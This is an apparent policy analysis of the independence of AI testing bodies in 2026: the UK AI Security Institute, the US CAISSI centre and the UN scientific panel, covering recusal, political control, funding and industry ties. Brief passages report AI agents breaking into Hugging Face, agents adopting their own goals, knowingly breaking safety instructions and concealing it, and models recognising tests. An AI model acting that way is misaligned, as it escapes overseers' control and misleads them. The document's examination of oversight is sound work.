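| What would protect ARIA's independence? | Clifford would recuse himself where a decision could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA would make no partnership with Anthropic while he remained, and would report to the department every two weeks. |
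| What would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic? | Clifford had to ensure that nothing he learned as chair was used to Anthropic's advantage, and ARIA had to control what it shared. |
| Can a conflict be too serious for recusal? | No direct answer. Officials would look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures. |

Clifford stayed on as interim chair until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. The two jobs overlapped by about nine weeks, with no cooling-off period.

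Onwurah's last question matters most for technical bodies. Recusal works well if conflicts are rare, such as when a panel member owns shares in one of fifty applicants. But a chair has to set priorities for the whole organisation. If much of its work concerns AI, a chair employed by a leading AI company would have to step aside constantly or interpret "disproportionate benefit" very narrowly. Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing his position. Officials had judged the arrangement workable, but it lasted only four days after becoming public.

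Clifford did not work for the institute, so his case does not show how it handles its own staff. But the institute's chair and vice-chair could face a similar problem if either took a job with a developer while keeping the post.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

Onwurah also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. McDonald left the questions about safety for Narayan to answer separately. By October the government was preparing tougher security measures and a call for international regulation, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

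On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties, made a detailed case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, or halt a release.

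ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go further and make the institute an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. It argues that the government has already promised to establish the institute in law.

The case for the present arrangement is that cooperation helps find problems early. Narayan told Computer Weekly that working directly with developers lets the institute find and fix vulnerabilities before a system is widely used. A law can require a company to hand over a model and certain documents, but it is harder to require engineers to explain informally which tests worried them. They might also say less to an organisation that could fine their employer.

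The September dispute gives some support to both sides. The institute lost access because nothing obliged the developers to provide it. But a British law requiring access would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal duty in the UK that conflicted with a request from the US government. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, as the business committee noted, so Britain's main leverage would be over their business in the UK. A company could respond by delaying the release of its models in the UK.

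Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. It could help British testing firms meet a common standard, build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use, and lead research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. They warn against spreading the institute's technical staff too thinly. These projects would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but ministers would not learn from them whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

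With legal powers, the institute would probably also need stricter rules on recusal and previous employment to remain independent. A former OpenAI employee at the institute can now test an OpenAI model and report the result, and the company remains free to disagree. If the report could block a release, OpenAI's competitors and critics would have much more reason to question that person's impartiality, and OpenAI might challenge a decision by someone who had come from a rival. But stricter rules would exclude some of the institute's most knowledgeable staff from the decisions where they are most useful. One solution is for the institute to supply the evidence and for someone else to decide. The business committee argued along these lines that decisions about acceptable risk should rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. This would also bring in a wider range of interests than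 a staff of specialists can represent.

### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they remained highly uncertain.

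Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a committee of MPs two passages from the letter the next day and published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript. Burnham proposed four principles: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and a focus on AI's benefits. He has committed to push for major safeguards before the UK hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

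The letter is some evidence that dependence on developers has not silenced the institute. Its directors gave a serious written warning about the developers' current course only weeks after the institute had regained early access to their models. But Burnham also told the MPs that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had become worried and thought governments should intervene. The warning therefore carried less risk for the institute than a public finding that one developer's new model was unsafe would have.

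Burnham suggested that the independent experts who verify developers' claims might be "embedded within the AI labs". Embedded experts would see evidence that outside testers miss, and would not have to wait for a company to send them a finished model. They would also work every day with the people they were checking, so the risk of cultural capture would be high unless the government rotated them between companies.

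## The US federal centre for testing AI models

A small unit of the US Commerce Department also employs specialists to test frontier models. Like the UK institute, it can test unreleased models only if developers agree. But its main difficulties in 2026 came from its own government. It had three heads within four months, and in June officials told it to stop publishing its results.

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),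 a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recalls that the first renaming raised expectations of a shift from safety to faster development, but the centre kept testing models.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 and leave nothing for computing. The budget request for 2025 may have been far larger. The Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, lists it as $82.7 million, roughly what the UK spends now.

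### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the centre. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. Within days he was out, and accounts of what happened differ:

- The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.
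- The Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and told the Daily Signal, Mitchell's outlet, that the department had decided to go in a different direction.
- Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that Burns lost the post four days into his tenure. Khanna (2026) added that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

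The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started and who made the decision. The department gives no reason in its version for changing its mind, so on that point it is compatible with the Post's. Anthropic was out of favour. In February the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label unconstitutional.

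Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Commerce had not mentioned this in its April statement, when it presented Fall as the centre's next director, with the scientific leadership to keep America ahead in evaluating models. Khanna, citing press reports, asked Lutnick why the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns.

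NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had become NIST's director only on 30 June. In July the department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

The centre has also lost other staff, though ABC News gives no number. The Longterm Wiki records 73 layoffs at NIST before the 2025 renaming but gives no figure for the centre. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the national cyber director's head of policy was leaving the White House, which further reduced the administration's technical expertise.

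### Past employment as a disqualification

Burns had a conflict of interest because he would have overseen tests of models from the company he had just left and from its competitors. A one-year cooling-off period would have excluded him, as it would anyone arriving from Google or xAI.

If the Post's account is right, the White House objected to one company, with which the government was in a dispute, rather than applying a rule of this kind. That is closer to a test of political loyalty than to a safeguard against bias. Researchers at a developer also cannot predict whether their employer will be in favour when they apply, and few people will give up a well-paid job for a post they could lose in its first week.

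A general ban on former employees of developers would be fairer but could leave the centre with less expertise. The UK institute's recent chief technology officer and chief scientist had both worked at OpenAI, so neither could have taken the job under such a ban. The size of the loss depends on the post. An experienced science administrator like Fall can run a testing centre if the people under him know the models well. It is much harder to replace the person who has to work out why a model's score dropped between two versions of a test.

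Recusal would have been a middle course. By May the centre had agreements with five developers, and Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic, and perhaps OpenAI, to a deputy. As in Matt Clifford's case in the UK, recusal would have helped less with decisions that affect every developer, such as which risks to test first. But unlike Clifford, Burns would not have been working for Anthropic at the same time.

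### Results that stay inside government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. It also tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for testing what the models can do in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in that process, although its centre was the government's main tester of AI models.

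A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share its findings with other agencies.

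Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, but a tester can usually publish its method and overall result without the dangerous details. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

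Despite the pause, NIST's website carried a joint assessment with the UK institute in July. The testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained, however, that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations where appropriate. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

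The pause also gave developers more control over what the public heard. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Anthropic announced at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may have reported their view accurately, but a developer can quote a favourable conclusion and leave out any doubts that came with it. Readers cannot check the quotation because the centre is not allowed to publish its report.

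### Control by politicians and control by industry

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story and reported that a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

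Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. This fear combines industry control, in which the centre would serve developers, with political control, in which it would serve the president and his officials. The two can occur separately. Officials may want to help a developer, but they may also want to punish one or avoid an embarrassing story. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers only the industry's influence.

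Most of what happened to the centre in 2026 looks political rather than driven by developers. If the White House removed Burns because of his time at Anthropic, it acted against a developer, and OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger centre just before the order to stop publishing. Some political direction is legitimate, because voters can hold a president responsible for deciding how much risk to accept more easily than they can a civil servant. But they cannot do so properly if the president's staff can change the test results behind that decision.

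Political control can, however, give companies another way to exert influence, because a company that can reach a cabinet member has less need to persuade the testers. Amazon reportedly took its concerns about Anthropic's models to the Treasury secretary shortly before the export controls were imposed. Those concerns may have been correct, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that the Commerce Department acted before the government could have begun the new classified tests.

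Safeguards against one kind of control may do little about the other:

| Safeguard | Effect on control by developers | Effect on control by the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period for staff | Weakens ties to past or future employers | None |
| Enough money for the centre's own tests | Reduces reliance on companies' evidence | Small, because officials can still withhold the results |
| Fixed term for the director, set by law | Small | Makes it harder to remove a director over one finding |
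| Legal duty to publish results | Makes it easier to spot findings softened for a developer | Makes it harder to suppress or change findings |

There is also a good argument for bringing the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need for this. The executive order supports the argument to some extent. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and a centre with more weight in the White House might have kept that work. Supporters also hope that being closer will bring the centre more money, although its budget was still $10 million in November.

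The UK institute's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still be independent. Its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser for a time, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the institute with more influence across government than its US counterpart. The institute could still publish its test results, and its directors' warning to the Prime Minister became public within a day. The US centre would be closer to the president when outsiders can no longer see most of its findings.

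### What industry supplies

The centre has always depended on companies to do its work. According to an unofficial timeline by the EA Crux Project, it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The centre renegotiated both under Trump, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release and do related research.

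A few days later the centre deleted the announcement from its website. CNN's Hadas Gold reported that the White House had asked it to, because the announcement would conflict with an executive order. The deletion made it harder for the public to find out which developers had promised access, though it did not cancel the agreements.

Access alone does not produce useful findings. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The US centre may have found some that the companies left out or the government classified, but the gap is about what one would expect given the difference in budgets.

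The centre also has a consortium of outside organisations, with more than 290 members according to the Longterm Wiki. The consortium held its first full meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024. Its size gives the centre many people to consult, but as on the EU's standards committee, the organisations that can pay someone to do the work are likely to have the most influence.

Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, worked with the centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The two announced a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale released the resulting test on 28 October 2026. It is meant to measure how much a model helps a novice and where its safeguards fail. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

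Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% interval around 67% runs from about 63% to 71%, so the best models' lead over the typical one is unlikely to be chance. More worryingly, models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find this.

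The government kept some control over the work. It chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The questions are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

Whoever writes a test makes some of the important judgments, such as which questions count as dangerous and what a good answer looks like. A centre too small to write its own chemistry test may also struggle to find the flaws in someone else's. Meta, which develops AI models itself, bought a 49% stake in Scale four months after the partnership began. The centre should therefore check a sample of DualChem's questions and gradings with chemists who have no connection to Scale or Meta. These concerns don't make DualChem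 a bad test, and without Scale the centre might not have one like it. Fenkell offered to build similar tests in any field the government wanted. If the government accepted, it would gain tests quickly but depend on one supplier for much of what it knew about dangerous models.

### The president's council

Trump has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts and business leaders, for a report on AI risks. Its co-chairs are Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. The members include technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

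Zuckerberg knows what a developer can afford and how quickly it can change its plans, and that knowledge could be useful in a report on AI risks. But Meta develops AI models, so he has a direct financial interest in which risks the council calls serious. The EU's scientific panel would exclude him for this reason. By May, the centre had announced testing agreements with five developers, but Meta was not one of them.

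The council only advises, whereas Burns would have run a testing programme, which is some reason to judge their conflicts of interest differently. But if the Post's account is correct, the same White House treated past work for one developer as disqualifying and accepted the current head of another as an adviser on AI risks. The report would be more credible if it named the members who drafted each part and if Zuckerberg took no part in any recommendation on rules for developers.

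A limit on service can achieve little if an official keeps his access to the president after leaving, as Sacks did. As a special government employee, he could work only 130 days, which he spread out, and he left the White House when they ran out. The Brennan Center cites media reports that he later helped persuade Trump to hold back the executive order. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, and Sacks dropped his opposition after the administration cut this to 30.

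Industry may soon get a more formal role. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six developers have joined the resulting accord and that the government may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. The new Super Intelligence Force is to carry out the accord, but it has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises. The centre would be an obvious choice for this work, but it would probably need more staff and a larger budget.

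### Proposals for rebuilding expertise

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. This would prevent a future commerce secretary from abolishing it. Congress would have to add separate provisions to increase the centre's funding, protect its director and restore publication.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a much larger centre. Its paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would give the centre separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research, and have it coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could instead fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. It also wants Congress to pay for AI specialists across government. CISA,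 one of the agencies responsible for the new classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

A third proposal relies on existing government contractors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, though federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. They also have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity.

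This would probably be the quickest way to get assessors without financial ties to developers. But the research centres depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, which exposes them to political pressure, especially in a case involving a company that the department is fighting in court. Their general AI experience may also not include recent work on frontier models. To keep up, they would need regular access to new models and perhaps some former developer employees.

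OpenAI wants the existing centre to have more money and support. The company may benefit, because a respected federal tester could reassure customers, and one with enough staff could finish its reviews faster. A voluntary testing centre also constrains the company less than a licensing authority would. This doesn't make the request a bad one. If Congress provided the money and wrote the mandate itself, the centre could hire more of its own testers and rely less on OpenAI's account of its models.

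## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to be credible to nearly 200 governments, while the US centre answers to one. The United Nations therefore chose the panel's 40 members partly for where they come from. They are nationals of 37 countries, including eight in Africa and four in Latin America and the Caribbean. The EU's scientific panel also has members of 37 nationalities, but nearly all of them come from Europe, North America or Australia.

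The UN panel summarises existing research in an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The panel does not recommend policies or cover military uses of AI, and it cannot require a developer to hand over documents or a model.

### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

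The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), known as resolution 79/325, set the main rules:

- Members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of a government or employer.
- No more than two may share a nationality, and no more than two an affiliation.
- Employees of the UN system may not join.
- Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members must keep disclosing them after their appointment.
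- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the autumn of 2025, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026, for terms ending on 11 February 2029.

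The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* stated that the work is unpaid. In its first three months the panel held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day meeting in person. Most members probably missed some of them. Like the EU panel's unpaid tasks, this workload favours people with secure salaries. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries but does not mention lost earnings.

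As with the EU's panel, nationality is a rough measure of breadth. Eight members hold posts at US universities, although only two are American. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. The limit of two members per institution prevents a few institutions from dominating, and Princeton and ETH Zürich have both reached it.

The panel's breadth has nevertheless affected what it writes about. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) points out that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as East African scams that use mobile money. A panel of model testers from a few rich countries could easily have missed these problems. Two members, Tuka Alhanai and Anna Korhonen, co-wrote studies of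 how AI serves different languages, which the report cites.

### Objections from the United States and Ukraine

The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Its representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. No choice of members would have satisfied a government that rejects any UN role, but the complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants,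 but these do not explain why it chose these 40 people over other qualified candidates. The main group of developing countries had also asked for a transparent selection, though it welcomed the result.

American opposition could make the panel's work harder, because most leading developers are in the United States and the panel relies on what they choose to share. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold new models from the UK institute. These companies have even less reason to help a UN panel that their government opposes.

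Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that also develops AI models. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without voting against the other 39. The resolution excludes UN staff from the panel but not people who work for governments or state-owned companies.

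### Members who work for AI companies

The EU bans employees of AI companies from its scientific panel, but the UN does not. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page describes their work:

| Member | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
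| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Leads research on alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist, specialising in generative AI and AI agents |

The UN has a reasonable case for admitting them. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the panel's report, so companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The panel also has less power than its EU counterpart, whose alerts can lead to action against a particular developer, and four people out of 40 cannot force a conclusion on the others.

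The panel works by broad consensus, so one well-informed objection from a member who works for an AI company can soften a sentence, and readers will not know who raised it. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for developing countries, notes that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Company staff also owe their employers confidentiality, which may prevent them from sharing the knowledge that makes them valuable to the panel. Drug regulators' records offer some evidence on how experts with company ties vote, but the UN panel publishes no votes to compare.

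The panel's brief on the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. The brief dealt with the conduct of OpenAI, which competes with Google and Meta and has Microsoft as a major investor. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests but has no rule on recusal.

Only Nickel's biography mentions frontier models. Barral's knowledge of medical AI and Tadesse's experience in Kenya are useful to a panel with such a wide remit, but many people outside the large developers know these subjects too. The UN has therefore accepted several conflicts of interest without gaining much of the rare expertise that would best justify them.

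### How many could judge a model evaluation?

The biographies are only a few lines long, but they allow a rough count by main field:

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| AI safety or alignment | 3 |
| Machine learning, language models or AI agents | 10 |
| Other computer science, data science or computing infrastructure | 8 |
| AI in science, health or industry | 9 |
| How people interact with computers | 4 |
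| Ethics, governance, journalism or social effects | 6 |

The three in the top row are Nickel, Yoshua Bengio and Qinghua Lu, who works on AI safety at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. No biography mentions testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The 13 people in the top two rows could probably question the design and statistics of a model evaluation. Far fewer of them are likely to know from experience whether the testers got the best performance out of a model. The count may miss some relevant skills. Hoda Heidari, for example, is counted under social effects but also holds a post in machine learning.

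This mix follows from what the UN asked for. Its call for candidates listed reliability, safety and alignment as one entry among dozens, alongside robotics, agriculture and smart cities. The EU recruited specifically for supervising general-purpose models, and its panel includes at least one experienced tester, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

The shortage matters less for a review of published research than it would for a testing institute. The preliminary report soundly explains why model evaluations can mislead, citing problems such as models memorising answers or recognising that they are being tested. On test recognition, it cites a paper that Hobbhahn co-wrote. But summarising known problems is easier than deciding whether they affect a developer's latest result. The panel is allowed to set up working groups and consult outsiders informally, so it could bring in evaluators for that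 work without giving them seats.

### The report and the first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, within four months of its first meeting. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. It also finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the changes.

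Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make three main criticisms:

- The report names the panel's donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests.
- It presents a broad consensus and does not show where members disagreed, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's job.
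- It warns that developers test their own models, then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

The complaint about evidence is only partly fair. The report's chart of test scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that is not a developer. The report's estimate of how fast AI agents are improving comes from METR's research. Both groups still depend on companies for access to the newest models.

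The criticism of the consensus is stronger. The report states that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings nearly everyone accepted, which divided the panel, or whether members from AI companies objected to any. At the appointment vote, the UK's representative had urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedures.

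Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's conclusions. According to its FAQ, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which partly answers the question. UN staff do help with the writing. Three editors and, from various UN bodies, nine rapporteurs supported the preliminary report, but the editors take direction on content from the panel.

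Other critics objected to the report's substance. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report obscures people's role in what AI does. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* agreed with the panel that countries which rely on foreign models can lose control over them, but argued that a global AI fund would be an inadequate remedy.

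The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, about two months after the break-in. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Governments received the brief while the incident was still a live political issue, but the quick release meant that the text was "advance unedited". Oweke also notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

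Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The brief was critical of OpenAI, which counts against the idea that such ties softened it. But outside ties can also influence which subjects a panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues had already observed that the July report's emphasis on frontier models and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not question those members' integrity, but wanted the panel to explain how it ranked its topics.

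Published declarations of interest would at least let readers check individual members' ties before relying on a report. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

### One expert on five bodies

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, has also served on most of the other bodies that assess frontier models or write rules for them:

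| Body | Bengio's role |
|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Co-chair |
| EU scientific panel | Member |
| EU code of practice | One of the 13 drafters |
| UK AI Security Institute | Member of the advisory board |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair |

Governments have good reason to keep choosing him. He is the world's most cited computer scientist, has studied the risks of advanced AI and does not work for a developer. Few people have comparable expertise and independence, and fewer are well known enough to reassure a government that cannot judge the science itself.

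Other connections are less visible. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian member of the UN panel, is also an author of the International AI Safety Report. Liming Zhu represented Australia on that report's advisory panel, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Zhu works at CSIRO, as does Lu. Several people from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, contributed to the UN's preliminary report.

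Shared members can carry knowledge between bodies and save them from repeating work, but they make agreement between the bodies less informative. Suppose three panels each have a 20% chance of missing a serious risk. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all follow the same expert, it is 20%. The real figure presumably lies in between, since Bengio is one of 40 members on one panel and one of 60 on another.

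The overlap extends to the evidence, since the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report to support its own statement that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A minister who finds the same point in both documents might assume that two groups reached it independently, although Bengio led the work on both.

The International AI Safety Report handles representation differently from the UN panel. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series. The Expert Advisory Panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) has one nominee from each of 29 countries and one each from the EU, the OECD and the UN. A separate team led by Bengio writes the text, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The nominees comment on the drafts, but the experts have full discretion over the content.

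The Safety Report separates broad representation from expertise, much as the EU does with its forum and its scientific panel. Its chair can recruit writers for their expertise, without filling a quota, while governments see the text early and have a chance to correct it. But most countries had no nominee on the report's advisory panel, and those that did could advise on the framing but not decide it. On the UN panel, the same 40 people have to provide both the representation and the expertise, but people from Uganda or Saint Kitts and Nevis take a direct part in writing the conclusions.

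### How the climate panel renews its authors and leaders

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried to combine expertise and representation since 1988. Its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a reason to accept the findings but also a chance to weaken them. A full assessment takes six to seven years, according to Oweke. At that pace, a report on frontier models would be out of date long before it appeared.

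The IPCC's method of choosing authors would be easier to copy. For each report, the IPCC recruits a new team from people nominated by governments and observer organisations, and its procedures call for a mix of experts with and without previous IPCC experience. By its own figures, more than 60% of the authors and editors it chose in 2010 for its fifth assessment were new, as were 53% of those it chose in 2018 for the sixth.

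Regular recruitment has let the IPCC broaden its membership gradually. The share of authors and editors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 37% in the fifth assessment to 44% in the sixth and about half in the seventh, whose authors the IPCC selected in 2025.

The IPCC's leaders changed less often. In 2010, a chair could serve two six-year terms. That year, after errors in the fourth assessment, including a false claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers considered twelve years too long for such a fast-moving and disputed field, and recommended that the chair and the heads of the working groups serve for only one assessment. They also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy and recommended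 a strict one for leaders, authors and review editors.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Its experts disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews these disclosures, as Tucker and colleagues describe. This is less open than the European Medicines Agency's database, but it makes the committee responsible for deciding what to do about a conflict. Resolution 79/325 does not create such a committee for the UN panel.

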